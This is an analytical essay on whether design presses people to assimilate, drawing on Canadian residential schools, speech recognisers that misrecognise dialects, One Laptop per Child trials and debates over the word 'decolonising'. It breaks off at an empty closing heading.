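# Design as a Colonising Practice: How Technology Can Impose Assimilation, and What This Means for AI

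## Colonialism, coloniality and assimilation: the ideas the argument uses

One participant in a survey of voice-technology users in Atlanta had "learned to adjust my dialect for voice recognition systems", and another, on the Gulf Coast, puts on a "white voice" when they need Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to respond at once. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, collected these accounts from speakers of varieties of American English that such systems often misrecognise. Nobody ordered either speaker to change. Can a product still press people to give up their own way of speaking for that of a more powerful group, and how would anyone tell that pressure from ordinary adjustment to a tool?

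Some design theorists, disability scholars and decolonial writers (who study what colonial rule left behind in knowledge and culture) argue that products routinely carry the habits and values of dominant groups, and that everyone else has to conform to use them. They call this colonising, though other scholars dispute the word. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from the history of empire, and several of the terms have both a strict sense and a looser one.

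### Colonialism and what outlasts it

Colonialism is the rule of one people over another's land, labour and institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* reserves the word for the European project of settlement, dispossession and political domination that began in the sixteenth century, and tentatively distinguishes it from imperialism. The word comes from the Latin *colonus*, meaning farmer, and colonialism usually involved settlers who moved to a new territory and stayed loyal to their country of origin. Imperialism comes from *imperium*, meaning command, which a state can exercise from a distance. Both involve a government with officials, laws and often a date on which it ended.

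The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano uses the word coloniality for the hierarchies of people, knowledge and culture that colonial rule created and that outlast it. Quijano (2007), in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, describes how they took hold. The colonisers first repressed the conquered peoples' ways of producing knowledge and images, while taking over whatever was useful to them in mining and agriculture. They then imposed their own forms of expression and belief. At first they kept European learning out of reach, but later they taught it selectively, to draw some of the colonised into their institutions. European culture then became attractive because it "gave access to power". Meanwhile, the racial categories that colonial rule had invented came to look like facts of nature, and people were still sorted by them into kinds of work after colonial rule ended. Scholarship followed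 the same hierarchy, with Europeans treated as the people who produced knowledge and others as their objects of study.

Quijano's historical argument spans five centuries, and he offers no measure for separating coloniality from other causes of inequality. The idea is most useful for suggesting where to look, and each case then needs its own evidence.

Nigeria, independent of Britain since 1960, illustrates how coloniality lasts. Its education minister, Tunji Alausa, announced that English would become the sole language of instruction at all levels of education. No colonial official took part in the decision. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi (2026), in *Nigeria's new English-only language policy ignores classroom and social realities*, object that Nigerian classrooms are multilingual and ask for a more flexible approach. A defender of the policy could say that a country with hundreds of languages needs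 a common one and that English gives access to universities and jobs. That is a serious defence, but English gives that access largely because British rule made it the language of government and advancement, and a Nigerian minister can now choose it for sensible reasons.

Decolonisation, in the strict sense, is the ending of colonial rule, which national liberation movements achieved in much of the world after 1945. In a wider and disputed sense, it means undoing coloniality in knowledge, institutions or design. Even in the strict sense, decolonisation is incomplete, since Indigenous peoples in countries such as Canada and Australia still live within states that settlers founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Indigenous theorists disagree about how to proceed there. Dale Turner argues for working through the state's own legal and political institutions, while Glen Coulthard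 and Leanne Betasamosake Simpson would rather rebuild Indigenous law and governance from within. A community deciding whether to join a company's design process or build its own system faces a similar choice.

### Assimilation as a state policy

In assimilation, a minority gives up its own language, conduct or culture for those of a dominant group. Canada's government set out to bring this about through residential schools. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015) reconstructs the policy from official records and the testimony of former students.

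The Indian Act of 1876 defined who counted as an "Indian" in law and how a person could lose that status. A woman lost it by marrying a man without status, and a man could lose it by graduating from a university. In 1883 the prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, told the House of Commons that a child who went to school on the reserve and lived at home would learn to read and write but otherwise stay the same. He wanted children in central boarding schools, away from their parents, where they would acquire "the habits and modes of thought of white men". The government funded the schools and churches ran them. By the federal government's estimate, at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended them, and the last ones closed in the late 1990s.

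Language was a main target. Officials instructed principals to teach in English and to limit or end the use of Aboriginal languages, and inspectors treated hearing Cree in a school as a sign of bad discipline. Staff punished children for speaking their own language by strapping them or cutting their hair short. Raymond Hill, who attended the Mohawk Institute in Ontario, said he lost all of his language within a year. Some children kept speaking their languages in whispers in the dormitories at night.

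The commission also identifies a material motive. Canada had treaty obligations and wanted land, and if every Aboriginal person had been absorbed into the general population, no reserves, treaties or Aboriginal rights would have remained. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official in charge, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that the aim was to continue until there was "not a single Indian in Canada" still outside the body politic. The policy did great damage but failed by that standard, since the peoples it targeted still exist and former students forced the country to examine the schools. The commission calls it cultural genocide, meaning the destruction of the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group. Officials stated their intent in this case, but designers of products seldom leave such a record, and most of them probably have no such aim.

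### Forced, pressed and chosen

Assimilation is forced when law or physical power leaves people no way to refuse. In Canada, from 1894, an official with a warrant could enter a house, by force if necessary, to return a child to a school where the authorities had placed them. From 1920, the government could compel any First Nations child to attend such a school.

Assimilation is pressed when people are formally free to refuse it but are worse off if they do. Canada had promised in several treaties to provide schools on the reserves, but in many cases it did not. Parents who wanted their children to have an education could then only send them to residential schools, so no constable was needed to make these parents do it.

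Assimilation is chosen when people could have refused it without losing much, and examples are hard to find in the historical record. In Canada, apart from women who lost their Indian status through marriage, only 250 people gave it up voluntarily before 1920, although the law granted them a share of reserve land for doing so. Even these people may not have chosen freely, because Canada denied Aboriginal people who kept their identity full participation in political and economic life.

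The line between pressed and chosen assimilation is blurry for living speakers as well. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), a study of accents and synthetic voices, describes one participant who had developed a different accent "just to fit in better to society" and another who felt good about their own and would not change it for anyone. It is hard to say whether the first was pressed, and on Quijano's account the wish to fit in may itself be a product of the hierarchy. The most practical approach is probably to ask how much the speaker would have lost by refusing, which is a matter of degree.

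People also often adjust their speech without assimilating. A speaker may shift style to seem closer to a listener, suit a topic or make a joke, and then shift back, which sociolinguists call accommodation. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) includes a user whose Google assistant responds to "OK, Google" only in an accent that is not the user's own, and describes such users as having to assimilate to a standard white American accent. Strictly speaking, someone who does this for two seconds and then talks to their family as before has accommodated rather than assimilated. They are still under real pressure to assimilate, but only evidence gathered over years could show whether a dialect fades as a result.

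Assimilation differs from exclusion and integration. Exclusion keeps a group out of shared institutions, as Canada did in the 1880s with a pass system that was meant to confine First Nations people to their reserves and had no basis in law. Integration lets a group take part while keeping its own language and culture, and requires the institutions to change as well. First Nations leaders sought something close to this when they negotiated the treaties. They wanted to learn the settlers' ways of making a living and remain who they were.

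A policy called integration can work as assimilation. After 1945 Canada began moving First Nations students into ordinary public schools, which officials described as integration. By 1960 slightly more of these students attended public schools (9,479) than lived in residential schools (9,471). The provincial curriculum demeaned or ignored their history, so the children were the ones who had to change. When someone recommended textbooks relevant to them in 1956, an official replied that other needs could be met more easily. In 1970 parents at the Blue Quills school in Alberta occupied the building in response to a plan to send their children to a nearby public school. After seventeen days the minister agreed to hand it over to a Native education council.

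Exclusion and assimilation often operate together, because the prospect of being shut out pressures people to conform. A speech recogniser that fails on a dialect excludes speakers who will not change how they speak and pressures the rest to change.

### What counts as design

In this argument, design includes the choice of problem, the data, the rules and the defaults (what a system does unless the user asks for something else), as well as the everyday sense of how a thing looks and handles. Before anyone speaks to a voice assistant, its makers have decided whose recordings to train it on, how many errors are acceptable and in whose speech to count them, and what should happen when recognition fails. Usually, the user has to try again. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) treats such decisions as language policy. The comparison with the Nigerian case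 is fair, although newspapers report a minister's announcement and generally do not report which recordings a system was trained on.

Many of the later examples concern language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. At every stage of building one, somebody decides what a good text or a good answer is. The makers first collect text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and filter out what they consider poor or unsuitable. In the next stage, pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) predicts the next fragment of each passage, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text, most fluently in the languages and styles that were common in the collection, but it makes a poor assistant. The makers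 therefore train it further on sample conversations and, increasingly, on tasks with checkable answers. In preference training, human raters or other AI models compare alternative answers, and a program adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. Companies also write rules of behaviour on matters such as what to refuse and how to handle contested topics. They use these rules to guide the raters, to produce training examples or as standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

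### A working test

The test below is this reference's own, and every later section applies it. A design presses people to assimilate when:

1. its makers have built a dominant norm into it, meaning a way of speaking, behaving or valuing that belongs to a more powerful group and that people treat as the normal one;
2. people who do not meet the norm pay a cost;
3. the affected group had little say in the design;
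4. members of the group cannot easily leave the design or alter it.

All four conditions are needed, because each rules out a different kind of case. A chess program rejects illegal moves, but the rules of chess are not the customs of a group with power over the players. A phone may arrive set to American spelling, but a British owner can change it in a few seconds. When speakers of a minority language agree on a standard spelling, some of them have to relearn how to spell words, but they had a say. A player who dislikes a video game that accepts only Japanese voice commands can play something else.

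A design that meets all four conditions is not necessarily wrong. International aviation relies on English as the common language between pilots and controllers. A pilot from Brazil may have to study English for years, had no say in the choice and cannot opt out, but the shared language helps to prevent collisions. The test detects pressure, and whether that pressure is justified depends on its benefits and on whether another arrangement would provide the same benefits with less burden on the people who now bear it.

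The voice assistants in the opening case meet some of the conditions more clearly than others. The norm is fairly clear, because Liang and Wassink attribute the errors mainly to training data in which Standard American English predominates, most of it from white speakers. The burden on users is also fairly clear. Of the 215 respondents, 82.8% repeat themselves when a system fails, and 58.1% of those in Atlanta change the way they speak. One person there reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". But the figures cannot show how much heavier the burden is than for standard speakers, because the respondents were not a random sample and the study had no comparison group. Standard speakers also sometimes have to repeat themselves to machines.

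The evidence about how much say respondents had in the technology is indirect. They believed that it "wasn't made for" them, but the researchers did not study how any company made its decisions. Three quarters would give recordings of their voices to improve the systems, though people who supply recordings have no control over how the company uses them.

Users cannot retrain a speech recogniser, but they can stop using it. About half of respondents (49.8%) said they stop using the technology when it fails them, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson, where most respondents were Native American. People who can type instead lose mostly convenience by stopping, but the loss is much greater for people who cannot physically use a keyboard or who have reached a telephone line that accepts only speech.

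## The argument that design colonises

If a speech recogniser presses people in Atlanta to change how they speak, better training data might do much to fix that kind of product. Some design theorists make a broader claim, that the problem lies in design itself, meaning the modern profession with its schools, methods and stock of familiar solutions. In their view, most of the problem would remain even if a recogniser worked equally well for everybody. Different people developed parts of this argument from about 1980 onwards, and the earliest of them were not writing about colonialism.

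### How things shape the people who use them

The American political theorist Langdon Winner asked in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, whether machines and buildings have political qualities apart from how people use them. One of his answers was that a design can settle a dispute within a community, much as a law can. His most famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly specified so that buses carrying poor and Black New Yorkers could not reach the beach. Later scholars doubted the story. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the parkway rules barred buses anyway.

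Winner's tomato harvester example holds up better, and it suits the later argument more because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a whole row of tomatoes in one pass. It was rough on the fruit, so plant breeders produced harder, less tasty varieties, and it was so expensive that it made sense only on large farms. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of farm jobs were lost. He also thought that buildings and buses shut out people in wheelchairs more because of long neglect than because anyone wished to exclude them.

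In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued that designers imagine a user with particular skills, tastes and motives, and then build the object for that person. She called the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out who does what and where. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for poorer countries. They wanted it to survive clumsy owners, so they gave it non-standard plugs and wires of fixed length, which prevented bad wiring but also stopped households from moving the lamp further from the panel. A controller cut the current to protect the battery, sometimes just when people wanted light, and some owners got an electrician to wire around it. So users can rewrite a script if they have the means.

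Anne-Marie Willis (2006) extended the point from single objects to whole ways of living. Ontological design is the view that the things people design in turn shape what those people are and can do. *Editors' Introduction* (Schultz, Abdulla et al., 2018) takes its definition of the term from a passage in which Willis writes that "we are designed by our designing and by that which we have designed". In a town laid out for cars, for example, residents drive and children cannot go far alone. In time, some of them become planners who see a street without parking as a mistake, and they lay out the next town. The idea is plausible, but it applies to anything people make, so it isn't enough by itself to identify which designs are colonial.

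### Where colonial history comes in

Part of the argument is historical. Tony Fry, an Australian design theorist, coined the word "defuturing" for design that uses up the conditions on which later life depends. He argues that the industrial way of life spread around the world through colonisation, and later through development and trade, displacing other ways of making things and living with them. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar makes a more philosophical argument in *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018). He argues that modern designers take for granted a single world of individuals and resources, which science describes and markets allocate. To these designers, people for whom a river is a relative seem merely to hold a belief about a resource. Escobar wants a "pluriverse", with room for many worlds, and he thinks communities can create it through design if they do the designing themselves.

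In her 2013 chapter *Decolonizing Design Innovation*, the design anthropologist Elizabeth Tunstall criticises the design profession's account of where new ideas come from. In that account, gifted individuals and companies innovate, their innovations spread modern values, and everybody else receives them as help. In a later book, she argues that the European modernist promise that technology would bring a better life to all leaves out the people whose land and labour it relied on. Matthew Kiem's doctoral thesis on the coloniality of design brings together Willis's and Quijano's ideas, with particular attention to settler Australia. On this account, a hierarchy can outlast colonial government partly because people go on living among things that suited that hierarchy.

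Kiem belongs to the Decolonising Design group, eight design scholars who began publishing online in 2016 and edited an issue of the journal *Design and Culture* in 2018. Put together, the argument that they and their predecessors make runs roughly like this:

1. Designed things settle questions about how people live together, often without any public decision.
2. Their makers build in a picture of the user, and people who do not match the picture have to adapt or find a way around it.
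3. Over time, the things people live among shape what those people are and can do.
4. The modern design profession grew up in industrial Europe and North America and spread with colonial rule and what followed it, and its members offer one way of living as the way for everyone.
5. Therefore, when its products and methods reach people who live otherwise, they press those people toward that one way of living, and so carry on part of the work of colonial rule without a colonial government.

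The first three premises are true of many things, including Polynesian canoes, and the fourth is a fair summary of a long and uneven history. But the conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. It follows only if the "one way of living" is in the particular product, not just in its maker's background, and if users can neither ignore the product nor rework it. Akrich's lamp owners could rework theirs. The conclusion therefore holds for some designs and not others, and has to be checked case by case.

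Ahmed Ansari, a member of the group, has pointed out a gap on the historical side as well. In the roundtable *What Is at Stake with Decolonizing Design?* (Abdulla, Ansari and colleagues, 2018), he says that Quijano and most other decolonial theorists traced histories of power but paid little attention to artefacts. With the partial exception of Escobar, they had not explained how regional techniques became one global technical system, or how objects helped sustain colonial power. Ansari wants that history to come before alternatives. This is a serious admission, because the missing history would connect premise 3 to premise 4.

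### Four claims that travel together

People who say that design colonises may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

The mildest version of the argument is that design served colonial rule. Historians can establish this from ordinary records of who commissioned a design and how they used it. The United States Land Ordinance of 1785 had surveyors divide western territory into squares six miles on a side so that the government could sell it in numbered lots. In the 1880s, Canadian officials demanded paper passes from First Nations people, which were also designed objects. This history doesn't show that design colonises today. Surveying served colonial rule as directly as any craft did, yet First Nations have since used maps to argue for their own land claims.

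A different claim is that design methods carry Western assumptions. To support it, a critic has to find the assumption in the method, show that the people concerned do not share it, and show that it made a difference. Barcham's *Design Processes and Tools as Oppression?* draws on two projects with the author's own hapū, or Māori clan, in which ideas of democratic participation and equality could be oppressive and damage a traditional way of life. For example, a workshop in which everyone votes with the same number of sticky notes could give a newcomer's opinion the same weight as an elder's, in a community where standing to speak may depend on age, descent or responsibility for a place. Some younger members might prefer the sticky notes, which would raise the question of whose version of the tradition counts. Still, a method can be Western without being oppressive. Barcham blames unreflective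 use and recommends choosing tools more deliberately, which suggests that the harm depends on how people use them.

The claim that design has colonising effects today is about outcomes, so it needs evidence of who changed, compared with whom, and how free they were to refuse. Nadine Botha's study of portable toilets in Cape Town, in the issue edited by Schultz and colleagues, treats sanitation there as a question of dignity that colonial domination still shapes. A historian could document this link through the laws that once decided where Black residents could live. That would be evidence of a colonial inheritance and of present injustice, but it has little to do with assimilation, because having to use a bad toilet does not make people give up their culture. We also cannot infer a design's effects from its designers' intentions, whether or not they meant to colonise.

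A single counterexample would refute the claim that design as such colonises, and Norm Sheehan's article on Aboriginal Australian conceptions of design, in the same issue, supplies one. A defender can reply that "design" here means only the modern profession. That is reasonable, but the claim is then about the history of an institution rather than the nature of designing, and institutions can change. Kiem does not claim that all design colonises. In the roundtable he asks designers to learn to distinguish designs that devalue and appropriate people and nature from designs that help people get away from that. Whether "colonising" is a fair word even for the narrower claims is also disputed. The best-known objectors are Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang and, on different grounds, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò.

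### Adding people or changing design

The Decolonising Design group wants to do more than bring in the groups that design leaves out. Schultz and colleagues call their project "radical rather than reformist" and say it is more about unsettling colonial forms than including difference within them. Kiem complains that departments usually add a few texts to the reading list, learn a new vocabulary and carry on, as though they could cut out the bad colonial parts and leave their core business alone. He judges a project by who controls it, who profits from it and whom it protects.

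With the voice assistants, for example, inclusion would mean recording more speakers of the dialects that the systems get wrong, paying them, and retraining the recogniser until the error rates match. The group would also ask whether the company should own those recordings, why a caller should have to talk to a machine, and whether the speakers would rather have the money for something they chose themselves. These are good questions, but they take longer to answer, and a person who cannot use a keyboard needs the recogniser to work this year.

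Kiem partly concedes this when he says that token inclusion is perhaps better than none. The harder objection is that the group gives few worked examples of the alternative, so a sympathetic designer may finish the texts without knowing how to work differently. Its members would probably answer that they are trying to avoid a ready-made procedure. Tristan Schultz, another of the founders, worries in the roundtable that businesses are emptying the word "decolonizing" of meaning, as they did with "sustainability".

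### One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child is a good test of the argument, because its leaders openly said they wanted to change cultures and because economists ran large randomised trials of it. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced the project in 2005. It was publicised as a $100 laptop for children in poor countries, but governments ended up paying about $200. The project reached 40 countries, and Peru took the most machines (902,000).

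*The Charisma Machine* (Ames, 2019), a history of the project based partly on seven months of fieldwork in Paraguay, traces the idea to Seymour Papert's theory of constructionism, which holds that children learn best by making things, ideally with computers and little instruction. The laptop's designers also drew on fond memories of their own first computers. Ames argues that they ended up with a machine for "technically precocious boys", idealised younger versions of themselves. In *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), she recalls the leaders saying that children would leapfrog the adults around them, teach themselves English and programming, and transform their cultures. She calls the hope of steering children away from the cultures they were born into a "sneakier form of cultural imperialism". In Akrich's terms, the laptop's script was written for a child who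 learns alone, likes taking things apart and does not much need a teacher.

Peru's government gave laptops to rural primary schools and let researchers choose the schools at random. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 open-source applications, three of them programming environments. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) studied 318 schools after 15 months, when the programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26% in the others, and at home the figures were 42% and 4%. Scores in mathematics and language did not improve, and the evidence of a gain in general cognitive skills was inconclusive. The bank found this unsurprising, since the laptops had no specific mathematics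 or language software and the programme did nothing to fit them into the curriculum.

*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether benefits emerged over time, using data up to 2019 from a different set of 531 schools. It compared 296 schools that had received the laptops from 2009 with 235 others. Second-grade exam results through 2016 rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations, a very small effect. The share of pupils moving up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point, and the laptops made no difference to how many finished school or enrolled in a university. An earlier version of the study, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), gave more weight to signs that pupils finished school late, but those results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The comparison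 schools received some laptops from 2011, which could hide an effect, though the findings hold for the early years, when the gap was widest. Teachers who had the training were no more skilled with computers afterwards. Pupils became better at using this laptop but not at using the internet, which hardly any of the schools had.

None of this measures assimilation. The exams cannot show whether children spoke less Quechua at home or came to think less of their parents' work. The trials do show that the machine had little influence on what happened in classrooms, and premise 3 depends on a thing influencing what people do before it can shape them.

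In Ames's fieldwork in Paraguay, about two thirds of the children hardly used their laptops. Of all the children, 15% had a broken machine, and the rest of the group who hardly used theirs found it dull or frustrating. The remaining third mainly used their laptops for games, music and videos, and taught one another how to get around the machines' limits. Almost none cared about the constructionist software. The project shipped only 1% extra laptops, and far more than that broke. Its leaders at first expected the children to do the repairs. By 2013, one participant generously estimated that 40% of the laptops were usable. A few children took to programming, all of them encouraged by a mother, aunt or other carer. Most of them then struggled because nearly all programming languages use English and a provincial town offered few opportunities.

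The project only partly meets the four conditions for pressure to assimilate. There was a dominant norm, and the children had no part in the design, although their governments decided whether to buy (India's education ministry declined in 2006, saying the country needed classrooms and teachers more urgently). But most children lost little, and they could easily leave by putting the laptop in a cupboard. Canada's residential schools had children day and night for years, and a laptop that a child can ignore is a much weaker means of assimilation. It is therefore fair to call the project a failed attempt at cultural change. That does not make it harmless, because poor countries paid for it. Ames adds that media companies shaped what the children did with their laptops, so some cultural influence may have come from the entertainment and very little from the educational plan.

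In *Response to Morgan Ames' Letter*, Almeida, Baranauskas and colleagues (2021), writing as educators in Latin America, accuse her of cherry-picking data and ignoring the region's own research, including a 150-page book on the laptops in schools. They also say that she treats Latin American scholars as unable to think for themselves, which is close to her own criticism of the project. The complaint about scope is reasonable, because her long fieldwork was in one country, and Uruguay, for example, reworked the idea into a lasting national programme. It does less to weaken the main finding on learning, because the evidence from the Peruvian trials does not depend on her work, and a study of Uruguay that Cueto and colleagues cite found no effect on school completion or entry to higher education there. Still, their objection shows how a critique of colonial design can leave out the local people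 who adapted the design and argued over it.

### Is humanitarian design a new imperialism?

In 2010, Bruce Nussbaum, an American writer on design and innovation, published a short article in *Fast Company* asking whether humanitarian design was the new imperialism. He had seen audiences in Asia take offence at well-meaning Western designers, and he wondered whether these designers were the new missionaries, studying village life in order to improve it in their own modern way. He wrote that India's establishment had kept One Laptop per Child out because it saw the scheme, which bypassed the country's policymakers, teachers and parents, as technological colonialism. He also asked why Americans who wanted to do good went to Africa and Asia and not to Native American reservations.

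Emily Pilloton, whose non-profit Project H was one of Nussbaum's examples, replied that she agreed about the danger and that her group had therefore turned to local work with people it would see again the next day. Much of this was in Bertie County, a poor rural part of North Carolina. Cameron Sinclair of Architecture for Humanity was less patient. He said Nussbaum had oversimplified and had overlooked the local architects and builders who did much of the work on projects like Sinclair's.

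Both replies have a point, and Nussbaum's question was cruder than the argument of Fry or Escobar because it was largely about where the designer came from. Distance does matter, because a designer who flies home does not live with the mistakes. But an American can be an outsider in Bertie County too, and a government can impose a bad scheme on its own villages. Sinclair's local architects may well know the place better, but they probably studied much the same textbooks as their foreign colleagues, so hiring them will not remove any assumptions built into the methods.

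### The designer's own tools

Patil, Cila and colleagues (2024), in *In conversation with ghosts*, apply that thought to AI. Much of the writing on decolonial AI is about data, labour and ownership. Patil and colleagues accept most of it but argue that design needs fixing too, because the tools designers use to decide what a system is for have their own history. The Design Council, a British body, has called one of these tools, the "double diamond", a "universally accepted depiction of the design process", the kind of claim premise 4 describes.

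Patil and colleagues mainly criticise the Futures Cone, a diagram that designers use to speculate about technologies that do not exist yet. It starts from a point, which stands for the present, and widens to the right into futures that are probable, plausible or merely possible. They argue that the single point treats the present as the same for everyone, when a Western designer's imagined dystopia may be daily life somewhere else. They also object that the cone omits the past and shows time as a line running in one direction, the same kind of line colonisers used to rank peoples as developed or undeveloped. Finally, the cone lies on a flat plane, which leaves out how problems affect one another.

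As an alternative they propose hauntology, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's pun on "ontology", which refers to how things that are gone, or that never arrived, still affect the present. A design team would begin by asking which past events and abandoned hopes still affect a place, and how different groups there remember them. One of their cases is Facebook, which expanded into countries whose politics it did not understand. By their figures, nearly 87% of a moderation budget went to North America, home to about 10% of its daily users. Under their approach, a team working on the platform in India would have started by examining the strained relations between communities and the state of the press.

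That sounds like good advice, and the diagram's omission of the past is a real defect. The evidence that the diagram does harm is weaker. Patil and colleagues analyse the drawing but do not observe designers using it. They say it could easily lead to something like the Refugee Run, an event at the 2014 World Economic Forum in which powerful people acted out life in a refugee camp, but they do not show that it did. As for Facebook, a company that wants quick growth at low cost would underspend on moderation abroad whatever diagram its designers used, and Patil and colleagues themselves mention executives who put profit before safety.

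Their case may grow stronger as designers hand more of the early thinking to AI. *The Hauntology of Generative AI in Design*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that such systems favour whatever is statistically probable and culturally dominant, so a team using one to generate ideas could reintroduce the assumptions even if it had chosen its other tools carefully. Researchers could test both arguments by giving several teams the same brief, such as designing a clinic's chatbot. Some teams would use the cone, some the alternative, and some an AI model to suggest ideas. Patients from the communities concerned would then judge the results without knowing which team had made what.

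## Whether "colonising" is the right word

Some of the strongest objections to calling design "colonising" come from scholars who have spent their careers studying colonialism. They worry that applying the word to a workshop method or a voice assistant makes it harder to see what colonial rulers took. Others think the word insults the people it is meant to defend, or is so broad that nobody could be innocent of it. The choice of word matters because the name for a wrong suggests who did it and what would put it right.

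### Land

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who work on education in the United States, had noticed colleagues calling for people to "decolonize our schools" in talks that never mentioned Indigenous peoples. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Tuck and Yang (2012) insist that decolonisation "brings about the repatriation of Indigenous land and life" and that the word has no synonym. By this definition, a department does not decolonise anything by revising its reading list. Their argument rests on how settler colonialism differs from other kinds. Elsewhere, colonial rulers extracted goods and labour for a distant home country. Settlers come to stay, so they need the land above all, and the people already living there are in the way. The dispossession continues for as long as the settlers hold the land.

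They call such gestures "settler moves to innocence", meaning ways of relieving guilt without giving up land, power or privilege. One of these moves, common in writing about design, is colonial equivocation, which means calling many different groups colonised without explaining how each stands in relation to settler colonialism. Saying that everyone is colonised implies that no one is a settler. Someone in Atlanta whose speech is misheard by recognition software suffers a real injustice, and may also own a house on land that the United States took from the Muscogee.

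But the definition is too narrow for much of the world. In Ghana the colonial power left, and Ghanaians won a government of their own. Tuck and Yang allow for this when they write that decolonisation will take a different shape in different colonial settings. In *Slavery is a Metaphor*, Garba and Sorentino (2020) dispute their theory even for settler states, objecting that it does too little to separate enslaved people from settlers. This matters in a city where many residents descend from people slave traders brought to the continent by force.

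*On Decolonisation and the University* (Gopal, 2021) also argues that British universities do have a use for the idea of decolonisation, and describes it as a metonymy rather than a metaphor. A metaphor names a thing after something it resembles, while a metonymy names it after something connected with it, as when people say "the Crown" for the state. By that standard, a critic who calls a design colonising has to show that it is connected with colonial rule, not just that it resembles it. English in Nigerian schools meets this test easily, because the laws and offices that connect it to colonial rule are on record. The Futures Cone, the designers' diagram with its single line of time, is a weaker case because it mostly just resembles something colonisers drew.

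The objection still holds for the verb "decolonise". A company that records more dialects and retrains its speech recogniser has done something useful, but it should not say that it has decolonised its product, because it has returned nothing to anyone.

Jomy Joseph, an industrial designer at the University of Oslo, also asks in *In Another Life Another Being* (2024) who can afford a decolonising practice and who is hiring designers for it. The answer seems to be mainly people with university posts. A designer in a company may argue for change in the boardroom and then run into the company's need for profit. Joseph's example of something better is the Lucas Plan. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British defence contractor that was about to cut jobs, surveyed their skills and machines and proposed 150 other products, including dialysis machines and hybrid engines. Management rejected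 the plan, and by 1981 the company had sacked Mike Cooley, one of the engineers behind it. Joseph calls the plan "a worthy accomplice to the decolonial project", while granting that the workers did not describe it that way. This looks like the equivocation that Tuck and Yang complain of, since a scheme to save British jobs gave nothing to the peoples Britain had ruled. The economic point still holds without the example, because if only salaried academics can afford decolonial design, it will probably go on producing papers and exhibitions.

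### Borrowing and remaking

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University (not the Georgetown philosopher of almost the same name), objects on behalf of people who adopt foreign ideas. Táíwò (2022), in *Against Decolonisation*, separates two senses of "decolonisation". He supports the first, in which a colony becomes a self-governing state. The second requires a former colony to give up every idea, institution and practice that keeps "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past", which he thinks is condescending. Africans debated and adapted European ideas before, during and after colonial rule. Some of the ideas they adopted, such as the principle that government needs the consent of the governed, were exactly what the colonisers denied them. Anyone who treats such borrowing as a sign of a colonised mind assumes that Africans cannot judge ideas for themselves. In a Fair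 Observer interview, *High time for Africans to reclaim their agency*, he asks why people think nobody can domesticate a language, when Canadians, Americans and Indians all have an English of their own.

Táíwò's opponents reply that few of them hold the second view. Nyamnjoh (2024) points out that neither Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o nor Kwasi Wiredu, the two authors Táíwò discusses most openly, holds it. Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, wanted people to examine the concepts they had inherited from colonial rule, which they might then decide to keep. But Nyamnjoh adds that some people do hold the view, and the reviewer in African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* has met the claim that Africans should renounce their "English" names. Thomas Meagher, in APA Blog's *For Modernity* (2023), accepts Táíwò's case against purging and suggests a third sense of decolonisation, which would remove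 only inheritances that still serve colonial purposes, not those with a mere colonial "tinge".

A design critic who condemns the double diamond because a British body promotes it makes the mistake Táíwò describes. The Latin American educators who responded to Morgan Ames about One Laptop per Child made much the same complaint as Táíwò.

His argument is weaker for many products than for languages, because nobody owns a language. Nigerians made Nigerian English by speaking it, without needing anyone's permission. A speech recogniser belongs to a company, and most users can do nothing to make it accept their English. People who download an openly released model and retrain it are closer to the position of a language's speakers. How much agency people have therefore depends partly on their own inventiveness and partly on the terms on which they get the technology.

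*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) describes a kind of decolonisation that does not require purity. Mollema takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who took it from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy. It means removing the borders that colonial rulers set up in land, body and mind. Decolonising AI would then mean abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI systems create or strengthen, for example through biometric checks that restrict movement or by presenting Western knowledge as universal. Mbembe says that difference should not mean disconnection. On this account nobody has to give up a foreign idea, so Táíwò's criticism mostly does not apply to it.

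Some borders protect people, such as a community's refusal to let outsiders have recordings of its ceremonies, so Mollema needs some way of deciding which borders should go. Openness alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on who controls the border and who would suffer if it came down. The account also covers lithium mining, electricity use and data colonialism (the appropriation of daily life as data), so it gives designers little guidance on what to change.

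### If all design shapes people

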